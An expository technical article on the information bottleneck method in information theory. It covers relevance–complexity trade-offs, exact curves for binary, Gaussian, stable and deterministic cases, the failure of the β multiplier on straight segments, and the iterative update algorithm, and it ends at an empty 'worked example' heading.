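# The information bottleneck: trading relevance against complexity with one encoder or several

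## What the information bottleneck trades off

The information bottleneck is a way of compressing data that keeps what matters for some other quantity and drops the rest. It belongs to information theory, the mathematics of how many bits a message needs. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) gave it its name and best-known form. Researchers have since used it to cluster documents, to design the internal representations of neural networks, and to judge how far a representation falls short of the best possible one. It also led to a much-disputed theory of deep learning.

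Tishby and colleagues started from the example of speech. A recording of a sentence takes orders of magnitude more bits than its transcript, so one could discard most of the recording without losing any of the words, if one knew which part to discard. Rate–distortion theory, the standard theory of lossy compression, gives an answer only after somebody supplies a distortion function d(x,u), which measures how bad it is to replace the signal x with the description u. Nobody can write down this function for speech, because it depends on the structure of the auditory system and even on the sounds a listener grew up with. Choosing a distortion function arbitrarily also means choosing arbitrarily which features of the signal matter, and those features are what one hoped to learn from the theory.

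The 1999 paper addresses this by introducing a second variable. If transcripts accompany the recordings, the relevant part of a recording is whatever helps to predict its transcript. If the speakers' names replace the transcripts, a different part of the same recordings becomes relevant. The same approach applies to protein sequences paired with their three-dimensional structures, or the firing of neurons paired with the stimulus that caused it. The method requires the joint distribution of the two variables, which the paper assumes is known.

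### The measures of information

The numbers in this section come from a toy version of the speech problem. A speaker says "yes" or "no" in a low or high voice, with all four combinations equally likely. Because the line is bad, the listener hears the wrong word one time in ten. The observation X is the word and pitch the listener hears, so it has four equally likely values. The target Y is the word the speaker said. All logarithms are to base 2, so information is measured in bits.

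- Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), is the uncertainty about an outcome, or roughly the number of bits per outcome that the best code spends on average. Here H(X) = 2 and H(Y) = 1.
- Conditional entropy, H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) H(Y|X=x), is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average once X is in hand. In the toy problem it is the entropy of a 90:10 bet, 0.469 bits.
- Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that X removes. It is symmetric, so Y removes just as much uncertainty about X. Here it is 0.531 bits.
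- Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) log [P(s)/Q(s)], is the average number of extra bits one pays for believing Q when the outcomes follow P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P = Q. Mutual information is a special case: the divergence of the true joint distribution from the one that treats X and Y as unrelated.

An encoder is a rule p(u|x) that turns each observation into a representation U, possibly with some randomness. It uses only X, so the joint distribution of the three variables is p(x) p(y|x) p(u|x). This makes U–X–Y a Markov chain, which means that U carries information about Y only through X. The chain holds because the encoder is built this way, and Tishby and colleagues stress that it is not an assumption about the data. A hidden-variable model, by contrast, places U between X and Y and assumes that U accounts for all the dependence between them.

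From the chain follows the data-processing inequality, which says that processing an observation cannot add information about the target. The proof is short. Given X, the target carries no further information about U, so

I(U;X) = I(U;X,Y) = I(U;Y) + I(U;X|Y) ≥ I(U;Y).

The term I(U;X|Y) measures, in bits, how much the description says about features of the observation that are irrelevant to the target. The same argument with U and Y swapped gives I(U;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

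### Relevance against complexity

The relevance of a representation is I(U;Y), and its complexity is I(U;X). A pair (Δ, R) of relevance and complexity is achievable when some encoder satisfies

Δ ≤ I(U;Y) and R ≥ I(U;X).

All such pairs together form the relevance–complexity region. Its upper edge, the greatest relevance at each complexity, is the bottleneck curve. A few encoders for the toy problem land at these points:

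| What the description contains | Complexity I(U;X) | Relevance I(U;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Pitch only | 1 | 0 |
| Word and pitch | 2 | 0.531 |
| Word only | 1 | 0.531 |
| Word on a random half of the samples, nothing on the rest | 0.5 | 0.266 |
| Word, flipped at random 11% of the time | 0.5 | 0.303 |

Dropping the pitch halves the complexity without reducing relevance. Going below one bit does reduce relevance, and the last two rows show that the size of the loss depends on the encoder. At half a bit, a slightly unreliable word retains more relevant information than a perfect word sent half the time, and no other encoder with that complexity does better. The fifth row also shows that the region is convex, because switching at random between two encoders, and labelling which one is in use, can reach any point on the straight line between them.

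The word alone is a minimal sufficient statistic, meaning a function of X that keeps all of I(X;Y) and can be computed from any other function that does. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that the bottleneck relaxes this idea in two ways, since it lets the encoder be random and lets it keep less than all of I(X;Y).

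There are two ways to pose the optimisation. The constrained form fixes one quantity and optimises the other. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, maximise I(U;Y) subject to I(U;X) ≤ R, while Goldfeld and Polyanskiy minimise I(U;X) subject to I(U;Y) ≥ α. Both trace the same curve. The other form, the one in the 1999 paper, folds the constraint into the objective with a multiplier β and minimises

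I(X;U) − β I(U;Y)

over all encoders. Here β is an exchange rate, the number of bits of complexity one will pay for a bit of relevance. Where the curve is smooth, the minimiser sits at the point where its slope is 1/β, so raising β moves the solution up the curve towards more detailed descriptions. The constrained form is the safer one to reason with, since on a straight stretch of the curve a single β fits every point and cannot pick one out.

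Values of β up to 1 are not useful, because an empty representation, a U independent of X, is then optimal. By the data-processing inequality, I(U;X) ≥ I(U;Y) ≥ β I(U;Y), so the objective I(U;X) − β I(U;Y) is never negative, and the empty representation scores exactly zero. For β < 1 it is the only optimum, because any other encoder scores at least (1 − β) I(U;X), which is positive. Each bit of relevance requires at least one bit of complexity, so a β below 1 gives relevance too little weight to justify encoding anything.

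*Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) shows that the real threshold for β can be far above 1. It equals the inverse of the largest ratio I(U;Y)/I(U;X) that any encoder attains. In the toy problem, that ratio approaches (1 − 2 × 0.1)² = 0.64 for very faint descriptions, so the solution stays empty until β passes about 1.56. Wu and colleagues also trained neural encoders to tell handwritten zeros from ones after flipping 20% of the labels at random. Accuracy stayed at chance below β = 3.25 and climbed sharply above it. With much noisier labels, the jump came at around β = 500. For 20% noise, the toy formula gives a threshold near 2.8, assuming the two digits are equally common and the encoder identifies them perfectly. The gap may come from the trained model's limited capacity, which Wu and colleagues note acts like extra uncertainty about the label.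 When an encoder learns nothing, β may therefore be too low even if the data are informative.

Readers should also check whether β multiplies the relevance term or the complexity term. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) puts it on the complexity term, so a larger β favors lower complexity rather than higher relevance. Papers also use different letters for the representation.

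| Source | Representation | Objective, in this text's letters | Certainly empty when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tishby and colleagues | X̃ | minimise I(U;X) − β I(U;Y) | β < 1 |
| Wu and colleagues | Z | minimise I(U;X) − β I(U;Y) | β < 1 |
| Goldfeld and Polyanskiy | T | minimise I(U;X) − β I(U;Y) | β < 1 |
| Zaidi and colleagues | U | maximise I(U;Y) − β I(U;X) | β > 1 |
| Bruno and Vaccaro | T | maximise I(U;Y) − β I(U;X) | β > 1 |

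Goldfeld and Polyanskiy's tutorial moves β from the relevance term to the complexity term when it turns to neural training. One line in section II.A of the tutorial by Zaidi and colleagues is more misleading. It mistakenly swaps the two axes, giving the relevance as I(U;X) and the complexity as I(U;Y). The introduction and the formula for the region a few lines later have them the right way round. The journal version repeats the error in section 2.1.

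### What the axes mean in coding terms

So far, mutual information is just a plausible measure of both relevance and complexity. Zaidi and colleagues remark that its use in 1999 seems to rest on that intuition, and that the link to a well-posed coding problem came later. The link is useful because it gives a bit on each axis a concrete meaning in terms of coding.

For relevance the key is logarithmic loss. The decoder receives a description u and answers with a probability distribution q over the possible targets instead of a single guess. When the true value turns out to be y, it pays log 1/q(y). A decoder that gave the truth a probability of 0.9 pays 0.15 bits, and one that gave it 0.1 pays 3.32. The expected loss for a given u splits in two:

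Σ p(y|u) log [1/q(y)] = Σ p(y|u) log [1/p(y|u)] + Σ p(y|u) log [p(y|u)/q(y)]
= H(Y|U=u) + D(p(·|u)‖q).

The divergence is never negative and is zero when q is the true conditional distribution p(·|u), so the minimum expected loss, averaged over u, is H(Y|U). Since I(U;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|U) and no encoder can change H(Y), maximising relevance is the same as minimising this loss, and each extra bit of relevance reduces it by exactly one bit. Courtade and Weissman (2011), in *Multiterminal Source Coding under Logarithmic Loss*, prove the bound for blocks of samples, even when the decoder may output a joint distribution over the entire block.

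In the toy problem, a decoder with no description loses 1 bit per word, and one that receives the word as heard loses 0.469 bits. If the second decoder is overconfident and assigns 99% probability to the word it receives, it loses 0.677 bits. The extra 0.208 bits are the divergence term, which comes from the decoder's poor calibration rather than from the description.

The same split, taken at a fixed observation x, solves the problem that the 1999 paper began with, which was that nobody could write down a distortion function for speech. The expected loss at x is H(Y|X=x) + D(p(·|x)‖q), and the first term does not depend on the prediction q. The avoidable loss from replacing x with u is therefore D(p(y|x)‖p(y|u)), which is the missing distortion function. Under this measure, two sounds are close when they lead to similar predictions about the word, however different their waveforms. Tishby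 and colleagues derived this divergence from their solution rather than assuming it. *The Information Bottleneck Revisited or How to Choose a Good Distortion Measure* later recast the method as rate–distortion theory with the divergence as its distortion measure.

A description can gain relevance without becoming more accurate, by sharpening its probabilities while leaving every best guess unchanged. However, a result by Painsky and Wornell, cited by Zaidi and colleagues, shows that minimising logarithmic loss in binary classification also minimises an upper bound on any loss that is smooth, convex and proper (meaning that the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss).

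The complexity term I(U;X) is a rate, in bits per sample, for long blocks of samples encoded together. It is generally not the length of the message for a single sample. The rate comes from counting codewords. About 2^(nH(X)) blocks of n observations are at all likely, and one codeword can represent about 2^(nH(X|U)) of them, those that have the right joint statistics with it. Covering every likely block therefore takes about 2^(nI(U;X)) codewords, and identifying one of them takes about n·I(U;X) bits.

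The last row of the toy table illustrates this. There U is the heard word with 11% of its values flipped. U is equally likely to take either value, so H(U) is 1 bit and writing down one value takes one bit. Yet its complexity is half a bit. To reach that figure, sender and receiver agree in advance on a list of roughly 2^500 strings, each a thousand bits long. The sender finds a string that disagrees with the thousand heard words in about 110 places and transmits its position in the list, which takes about 500 bits. The sender doesn't flip any values at random, because the randomness in p(u|x) is replaced by allowing the string to differ from the heard words.

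Goldfeld and Polyanskiy frame this as a remote source coding problem. An encoder observes n noisy versions of the targets and sends one of M messages, and the decoder returns n probability distributions. A rate R and a loss D are achievable if, for long enough blocks, (log M)/n and the average loss are arbitrarily close to R and D, or below them. The smallest achievable rate is the minimum of I(U;X) over encoders with H(Y|U) ≤ D. Setting D = H(Y) − α recovers the constrained form of the bottleneck, so codes can approach any point on the curve but cannot beat it.

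Sending a single sample can take more than I bits, where I = I(U;X). *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma* (Li, 2026) studies a stricter task, in which the receiver must end up with a U drawn exactly from p(u|x) and the two sides share unlimited random bits beforehand. The entropy of the message, which is within a bit of its average length, is then less than I + log(I + 2) + 1, a bound of nearly 108 bits when I = 100. Some such overhead is unavoidable in the worst case, since Li also proves that no bound in terms of I alone can improve on I + log I plus a small constant. Over n independent samples, the total excess typically grows only like ½ log n, about 5 bits for a thousand samples plus a constant, so the average number of bits per sample tends to I.

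A reported complexity of 10 bits does not mean that each sample's representation can be stored in 10 bits. For storing samples one at a time, without block coding, the representation's entropy H(U) may matter more. The deterministic information bottleneck, a variant of the method, penalizes H(U) instead and produces hard clusters, so a given sample is always assigned to the same cluster.

### Earlier versions of the problem

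The optimisation problem predates the name "information bottleneck". In *A conditional entropy bound for a pair of discrete random variables*, Witsenhausen and Wyner (1975) sought the minimum H(Y|U) for a given H(X|U), with U and Y independent given X. Because H(X) and H(Y) are fixed, this minimum as a function of H(X|U) gives the bottleneck curve in other coordinates. Witsenhausen and Wyner were not interested in learning and, according to Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, used the optimisation to simplify a proof about the common information of two variables.

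In the same year Ahlswede and Körner (1975), in *Source coding with side information and a converse for degraded broadcast channels*, reached it through a communication problem, which Courtade and Weissman credit to Wyner as well. One encoder, the helper, sees X and another sees Y, and the decoder must recover only Y, with a small probability of error. If the helper describes X at a rate of I(U;X), the other encoder needs to send only H(Y|U) bits per sample. This gives relevance a second concrete meaning, the number of bits per sample that the helper saves the other encoder. In the toy problem, a helper that passes on the heard word at one bit per sample saves the other encoder only 0.531 bits, so using it is worthwhile only if the helper's bits are much easier to send.

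Tishby and colleagues interpreted this existing optimisation as a definition of relevant information and added an iterative procedure for finding good encoders.

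## Cases where the trade-off curve is known exactly

Computing the bottleneck curve is hard in general, and Bruno and Vaccaro list only a handful of joint distributions for which it has an exact formula. These make good test problems, because a program that cannot reproduce the known curves should not be trusted on data where the answer is unknown. Some of the curves are straight lines, and on these the usual method of sweeping β fails even when the program is correct.

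### Binary variables

The simplest case is the toy problem without the pitch. The target Y is a fair bit, and the observation X is a copy of it that has a probability p of being wrong. Write h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) for the entropy of a bet with odds q to 1 − q. The best representation U is X with a second random flip, of probability q, and Zaidi and colleagues give its coordinates as

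R = 1 − h(q) and Δ = 1 − h(p⋆q), where p⋆q = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

The quantity p⋆q is the probability that exactly one of the two flips happens, in which case U differs from Y.

No other encoder does better, because of a convexity result called Mrs. Gerber's lemma. Any value u of a representation leaves some uncertainty about X, say h(q), and therefore an uncertainty of h(p⋆q) about Y. The lemma states that h(p⋆q) is a convex function of h(q). An average of points on a convex curve lies on or above the curve, so for a fixed average uncertainty about X, the uncertainty about Y is lowest when every u leaves the same uncertainty about X, as it does with a symmetric flip. An encoder that sends the perfect word half the time and nothing otherwise mixes values that leave no uncertainty about X with a value that leaves a full bit, which is why it did worse than the slightly unreliable word in the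 toy table.

For p = 0.1 the curve passes through these points:

| Second flip q | Complexity R | Relevance Δ | β that selects the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5625 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.075 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.320 | 1.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.919 | 0.506 | 2.72 |
| 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.528 | 3.95 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.531 | infinite |

At q = 0.1, then, 0.531 bits of complexity buy 0.320 bits of relevance out of a possible 0.531. The last column is the inverse of the curve's slope, which is

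dΔ/dR = (1 − 2p) · log[(1 − p⋆q)/(p⋆q)] / log[(1 − q)/q].

The first entry in that column comes from an expansion around q = ½. If q = ½ − δ for a small δ, the complexity is about 2δ²/ln 2. The combined flip probability is ½ − (1 − 2p)δ, so the relevance is about (1 − 2p)² times the complexity. For p = 0.1 that factor is 0.64, and its inverse, 1.5625, is the toy problem's threshold for β.

Almost the whole curve lies between β = 1.56 and β = 4. A coarse sweep over β = 1, 10 and 100 would return an empty representation at 1 and nearly the complete word at both 10 and 100. Someone who saw only those results might conclude that the problem has no intermediate solutions.

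The same formula works when Y takes more than two values, provided X is still a fair bit and the channel between them has the right symmetry, though the relevance term then depends on the channel. Bruno and Vaccaro also cite a solution by Benger, Asoodeh and Chen for larger alphabets. It covers channels in which a symbol either stays the same or changes to any of the other symbols with equal probability. The curve is then the upper concave envelope of an explicit function, meaning the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below that function.

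### One Gaussian variable

For continuous data the standard test is a Gaussian signal in Gaussian noise. Let Y have variance 1 and let X = √snr · Y + N, where N is independent noise of variance 1 and snr is the signal-to-noise ratio. The curve is

Δ = ½ log(1 + snr) − ½ log(1 + snr · 2^(−2R)).

With snr = 3, the observation contains exactly 1 bit of information about the target. One bit of complexity gives a relevance Δ of 0.596 bits, two bits give 0.876 and three give 0.967. After the first bit or two, each additional bit of complexity cuts the missing relevance to roughly a quarter of its previous value.

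The proof rests on the entropy power inequality. The entropy power of a variable is the variance of a Gaussian with the same entropy, and the inequality states that the entropy power of a sum of independent variables is at least the sum of their entropy powers, with equality for Gaussians. A representation of complexity R shrinks the entropy power of X from 1 + snr to (1 + snr) · 2^(−2R), whatever form the encoder takes. Now write the target as Y = aX + W, where a = √snr/(1 + snr) and W, the part of Y that X cannot predict, has variance 1/(1 + snr). The inequality then gives

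entropy power of Y given U ≥ (1 + snr · 2^(−2R)) / (1 + snr).

Since Y has an entropy power of 1, the relevance is at most half the logarithm of the reciprocal of the right-hand side, which is the formula above. Adding Gaussian noise to X attains the bound. For snr = 3 and R = 1, the required noise has variance 4/3, while X itself has variance 4. The decoder then estimates Y with an error variance of 0.4375, compared with 0.25 if it observed X without the added noise.

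The slope of the curve at zero complexity is snr/(1 + snr), the squared correlation between X and Y. Here it is 0.75, so the optimal representation carries no information about X until β exceeds 4/3. It reaches one bit of complexity at β = 7/3.

### Gaussian vectors

Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved the problem for Gaussian vectors. Let Σ(X) be the covariance matrix of the observation X, and Σ(X|Y) its covariance once the target Y is known. Each left eigenvector v of Σ(X|Y)Σ(X)⁻¹ is a direction in the observation, and its eigenvalue λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the variance along v that Y leaves unexplained. Directions with small λ are therefore informative about Y. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method for relating two sets of variables, uses the same directions.

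The optimal representation is U = AX + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise with unit variance in every component. Row i of A is zero as long as β is below

βᵢ = 1/(1 − λᵢ),

and above that value it is the eigenvector vᵢ multiplied by √[(β(1 − λᵢ) − 1)/(λᵢrᵢ)], where rᵢ is the variance of X along vᵢ. This multiplier starts from zero at the critical value, so a new direction fades in without a jump. The dimension of the representation thus increases in steps while the curve itself stays smooth.

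The scalar formula explains the critical values. The observation's components along the eigenvectors are independent of one another, and each is a scalar problem with snr = (1 − λ)/λ. The question is how to divide the available bits among them. A good division gives every direction in use the same slope, since otherwise moving a little complexity from a flatter curve to a steeper one would raise the total relevance. Setting each slope to 1/β gives direction i a complexity of

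Rᵢ = ½ log[(β − 1)(1 − λᵢ)/λᵢ],

and a relevance of Rᵢ − ½ log[β(1 − λᵢ)]. A direction whose slope at zero, 1 − λᵢ, is below 1/β gets nothing.

Chechik and colleagues plot an example with λ = 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In bits, its transitions are as follows:

| β | What happens | Complexity R | Relevance Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | first direction enters | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | second enters | 1.58 | 1.16 |
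| 3.33 | third enters | 2.81 | 1.65 |
| 10 | fourth enters | 5.73 | 2.19 |
| infinite | nothing left to gain | infinite | 2.49 |

The paper uses nats, which are based on natural logarithms, rather than bits (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Its explicit formula for the complexities at which directions enter also lacks a factor of ½. By that formula, the second direction would enter at 3.17 bits, but the paper's own expression for I(U;X) gives 1.58 bits. A tutorial by Zaidi and colleagues reproduces the critical values 1/(1 − λ) correctly but puts β on the complexity term, so its thresholds should be 1 − λ.

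Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde (2025), in *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method*, use a picture of two-dimensional signals to explain why the best encoder ignores a useful direction at low complexity. They rescale X and Y so that the cloud of possible targets is a circle. Knowing X exactly would shrink the circle to an ellipse, narrow in the direction that X predicts well and wide in the other. Knowing only U gives a shape between the circle and the ellipse. As the complexity grows from zero, this shape contracts only along the well-predicted direction until it has the same proportions as the final ellipse. It then contracts in both directions and keeps those proportions.

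The second direction enters when the relevance remaining in the first equals the total relevance the second can supply. In the example, the first direction can supply 1.66 bits in total and the second 0.5, so the second enters once the first has supplied 1.16. From then on, the two directions share any extra complexity equally. Between β = 2 and β = 3.33, each gains 0.61 bits of complexity.

If the two directions are equally informative, both enter at the same time, and if the second carries no information about the target, it never enters. Galstyan and colleagues also show that the optimal encoder is not unique, because correlated components that encode along non-perpendicular directions can perform equally well. Even in one dimension, A and −A are equally good. A test should therefore compare values of R and Δ, and perhaps the number of dimensions, but not the individual entries of the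 matrix A.

Canonical correlation analysis finds the same directions as the bottleneck but weights them differently. In the example at β = 3.33, where only two directions are in use, the bottleneck weights are in a ratio of 3.9 to 1 after the directions are rescaled to have equal variance. The usual canonical weights, which Chechik and colleagues give as √(1 − λ), are in a ratio of only 1.3 to 1. The difference matters when a sensor must send its readings over a link of limited capacity, one of the applications the 2005 paper proposes.

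The critical value of β can be very high when X and Y are weakly related. In another example from the same paper, Y is a single number and X has two components, whose covariances with Y are 0.1 and 0.2. The smallest λ is 0.95, so the critical value is 20, and at β = 15 the output of the best encoder still doesn't depend on the data.

### Data with memory or heavy tails

Successive samples of real signals are seldom independent. For stationary Gaussian processes, whose statistics do not change over time, Bruno and Vaccaro credit Dikshtein, Weinberger and Shamai with finding the optimal relevance per sample in the limit of long blocks. Their solution uses water filling to distribute the available bits across the signal's frequencies, just as the vector solution distributes them across directions.

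Finite-state Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, have no such formula. Before a chain settles into its long-run distribution, its distribution changes at every step, so in principle it needs a different encoder at every step. Tabbara, Fahs and Assaad (2026), in *On the Information Bottleneck for Ergodic Finite-State Markov Chains*, solve the problem once, for the long-run distribution, and give conditions under which the resulting encoder becomes optimal as time passes. That single problem may still have to be solved numerically.

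Heavy-tailed data come closer to a closed form. Park, Fahs and Assaad (2026), in *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables*, study a target and noise that both follow a symmetric stable distribution. This family includes the Gaussian, and its other members have infinite variance. A stability index α measures how heavy the tails are, with α = 2 for the Gaussian and α = 1 for the Cauchy distribution. If ρ is the ratio of the target's scale to the observation's, the best encoder of the form "multiply X by a constant and add stable noise" achieves

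Δ = (1/α) log[2^(αR) / (ρ^α + (1 − ρ^α) · 2^(αR))],

and it stays empty until β passes ρ^(−α). At α = 2 this is the scalar Gaussian curve again.

For α < 2, however, the formula is only a lower bound on the true curve. Park and colleagues prove that above the threshold some other encoder always does strictly better, but nobody has yet found the best one. For Cauchy variables with ρ = 0.7, the linear encoder achieves 0.62 bits of relevance at one bit of complexity, out of 1.74 available. A correct numerical method should find at least 0.62 bits at that complexity, and a higher value may well be right. The linear encoder's shortfall vanishes exponentially as R grows, so it is hard to detect at large complexities.

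### Two straight lines

In the erasure case the target is a copy of the observation that goes missing with probability ε, regardless of its value. Then

Δ = (1 − ε)R for R up to H(X).

The erasures are independent of X, and therefore of U. When the target is missing, U carries no information about it. When the target is present, it equals X, so U carries I(U;X) bits about it. The average is (1 − ε) I(U;X) for every encoder. With ε = 0.25, any encoder that retains one bit about X gets 0.75 bits of relevance. The formula does not apply if the observation is the damaged copy and the target is intact, because an encoder could then waste bits recording which samples are missing.

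The second straight line belongs to deterministic targets, where Y = f(X) for some function f. Examples are the parity of a number, or the class label in a data set that gives every input a single label. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that

Δ = min{R, H(Y)}.

Relevance Δ cannot exceed complexity R, by the data-processing inequality, or H(Y), the total uncertainty about Y. An encoder reaches this bound by computing Y from X and sending it with probability θ, and otherwise sending a blank. The message carries no information about X beyond its information about Y, so complexity and relevance both equal θH(Y). Raising θ from 0 to 1 moves the solution up the diagonal to the corner at R = Δ = H(Y), beyond which the curve is flat.

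If the telephone line in the toy problem were noiseless, the input would determine the target exactly. The curve would then rise at 45 degrees to a corner at (1, 1) and stay flat after that. For ten equally common classes, the corner is at 3.32 bits on both axes.

This simple encoder also reveals a weakness in the method. At every point on the diagonal, an encoder that names a photograph's exact class some of the time and forgets the image the rest of the time scores as well as one that merges collies with retrievers before merging either with teapots. Kolchinsky and colleagues accept that interesting optimal representations may exist, but argue that the two information quantities do not distinguish them from trivial ones, so being on the curve is no evidence that a representation captures useful structure.

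### Why the multiplier fails on a straight line

Minimising I(U;X) − β I(U;Y) finds points on the curve by their slope, so it cannot distinguish between points on a straight segment. On the diagonal of the deterministic curve, Δ = R and the objective is (1 − β)R. The minimum is at R = 0 for β < 1 and at the corner for β > 1, while at β = 1 every point on the diagonal is optimal. A sweep over β will return only the two endpoints, plus an arbitrary point on the diagonal if it includes β = 1. The same problem occurs on the erasure curve, where the solution jumps at β = 1/(1 − ε). The deterministic information bottleneck also has this problem.

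A little noise in the target bends the line only slightly. If Y is within a small distance δ of being a function of X, every solution that can be found by varying the multiplier lies within order −δ log δ of the corner. The binary formula shows how the range of β narrows as the noise shrinks. Increasing complexity from zero to 0.92 bits moves β from 1.56 to 2.72 when p = 0.1, but only from 1.04 to 1.20 when p = 0.01. An optimiser with small errors could easily jump across the whole of the smaller interval.

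Kolchinsky and colleagues saw this happen with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used an approximate form of the objective to train a network whose representation was a pair of noisy numbers. Training produced only three kinds of solution across all values of β. One had full relevance and no real compression, with a complexity of about 11.5 bits, and appeared only when the objective put no weight on complexity. The others were the corner and the empty representation. The jump between those two came at β ≈ 2.2 instead of the theoretical 1, which they attributed to practical details of the optimisation.

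Somebody who wants only the corner, the shortest description that loses no relevance, can take comfort from all this, since almost any β above 1 will find it. For the points in between, one remedy is to solve the constrained problem directly, but standard optimisation software copes badly with a constraint on mutual information. Kolchinsky and colleagues instead square the complexity term. In this text's convention, their method minimises

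I(U;X)² − β I(U;Y).

On the bottleneck curve F(R), the objective R² − βF(R) is minimized where β = 2R/F′(R). As R increases, 2R rises and the slope F′(R) never does, so the ratio strictly increases and each β determines a single point. On the deterministic diagonal, F′ = 1 and β = 2R, so β = 4 gives a two-bit description of ten equally common classes. Any β above 6.64 gives the corner. Unlike the ordinary multiplier, this β has units, so a value calculated in bits must be converted for a program that measures information in nats.

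On MNIST the squared objective did find intermediate solutions, though not quite at the levels the formula predicts. At four settings for which the formula predicts 3.32, 3.32, 1.44 and 0.36 bits, the network sorted the digits into ten, six, three and one clusters. One three-cluster solution kept the digits 1 and 7 separate and grouped the other eight together, for about 0.92 bits. The network's design favoured hard clusters and could not produce the mixture of labels and blanks, so its solutions fell near the levels that clusters allow. Other runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently. With ten classes of nearly equal size, any grouping into eight, one and one scores about the same, so the objective does not favour groupings that look sensible.

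### A family of repairs

Squaring is one choice among many. Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, prove that any increasing and strictly convex function g of the complexity will do. Minimising g(I(U;X)) − β I(U;Y) selects the point where

β = g′(R)/F′(R),

so if the shape of the curve is known, one can calculate the right β in advance and train only once.

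The choice of g still matters in practice. If g is nearly linear, a small change in β can change the solution greatly. With g(R) = R^1.01, all the solutions from 0.1 bits to the corner of the ten-class problem lie between β = 0.99 and β = 1.02. If g is very steep, widely different multipliers give almost the same solution. With g(R) = e^(3R), the useful values of β run from 3 to about 64,000, and doubling β adds only 0.23 bits.

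Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues exploit the second problem by using g(R) = e^(η(R − r)), where r is the desired complexity and η is large. This function is close to zero below r and rises steeply above it, so it strongly penalizes complexity above r. With η = 200, multiplying β by a thousand moves the solution on the deterministic diagonal by only 0.035 bits. The user can therefore choose r directly and hardly needs to tune β, even when the shape of the curve is unknown.

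In their experiments, networks trained with a target of 2 bits on MNIST came close to that figure across a range of multipliers, as did networks trained with a target of 16 bits on TREC-6, a collection of questions in six categories. Six categories hold at most 2.58 bits, so a target of 16 is far out on the flat part of the curve. The true minimum of the objective is then back at the corner, but the penalty below 16 bits is so close to zero that in practice it doesn't push training there. On the flat part, therefore, the penalty only caps the complexity, and a network can stop just below the cap while carrying more than 13 bits unrelated to the category.

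## Computing the curve by iteration when the distribution is known

Most joint distributions have no formula for their bottleneck curve. When p(x,y) is a known finite table, people usually compute the curve with an iterative algorithm that Tishby and colleagues gave in 1999. The algorithm needs only sums and exponentials, but it can converge to a suboptimal encoder with no indication that a better one exists.

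### The condition an optimal encoder satisfies

The loop comes from setting a derivative to zero. Take the objective I(U;X) − β I(U;Y) and vary p(u|x), keeping the probabilities for each x summed to one. A change in p(u|x) also changes p(u) and p(y|u), but to first order these side effects only add constants. What remains is

log[p(u|x)/p(u)] − β Σ p(y|x) log[p(y|u)/p(y)] = a term that depends on x alone,

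where the sum runs over y. Now add β Σ p(y|x) log[p(y|x)/p(y)] to both sides. This quantity does not involve u, so the right-hand side still depends on x alone. On the left, the two sums combine into β times a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and solving for the encoder gives

p(u|x) = p(u) exp[−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|u))] / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. In rate–distortion theory the best encoder has the same form, with the user's distortion function d(x,u) in the exponent. Here the divergence takes that place, although Tishby and colleagues put no distortion function into the problem.

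The encoder therefore favours codewords (the values of U) that are common and whose prediction of the target is close to that of x. When β is small, the choice depends mostly on how common each codeword is, and as β grows, the closeness of the predictions comes to dominate. The divergence must be in nats when the update uses exp. A program that combines exp with divergences in bits runs at 1.44 times the stated β.

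### Three updates

The formula is not yet a solution, because p(u) and p(y|u) on the right depend on the encoder on the left. The loop starts from some encoder, computes these two distributions from it, and then repeats three steps:

1. p(u|x) ← p(u) exp[−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|u))] / Z(x)
2. p(u) ← Σ p(x) p(u|x), summed over x
3. p(y|u) ← Σ p(y|x) p(x) p(u|x) / p(u), summed over x

The 1999 paper misprints the last sum as running over y.

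The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard way to compute a rate–distortion curve, uses only the first two steps because its distortions never change. That problem is convex, so the algorithm reaches the global minimum. For fixed distortions, *Mutual Information Constrained Chernoff Bottleneck* (Tang and Han, 2026) states that if no codeword's probability grew by more than a fraction ε in the last update, the objective I(U;X) + β × (average distortion) is within log(1 + ε) of its minimum. The third bottleneck step changes the codewords' predictions and therefore the distortions, so a small ε shows only that the encoder is good for the current predictions, which may themselves be poor.

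Less is true of the full loop. Each step minimises the same function,

I(U;X) + β × (average divergence),

over one of the three distributions while holding the others fixed. The function never rises and cannot fall below zero, so its values converge. It is convex in each distribution separately but not in all three together, and the loop can therefore end at any stationary point, including a local minimum or a saddle.

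Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method*, show that the loop also works with losses other than logarithmic loss. They measure usefulness by how much the description reduces a decision-maker's expected loss. For a suitable loss function, the encoder update becomes p(u) exp[−β × (expected loss at x)], divided by a normaliser, and the other two updates stay the same. Logarithmic loss gives the original method. In their example with three observations, three target values and two codewords, the third observation went to the first codeword with probability 0.78 under logarithmic loss and 0.94 under squared error, at the same complexity. The loop still never increases the objective, but it is not guaranteed to reach a global optimum.

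### A worked example

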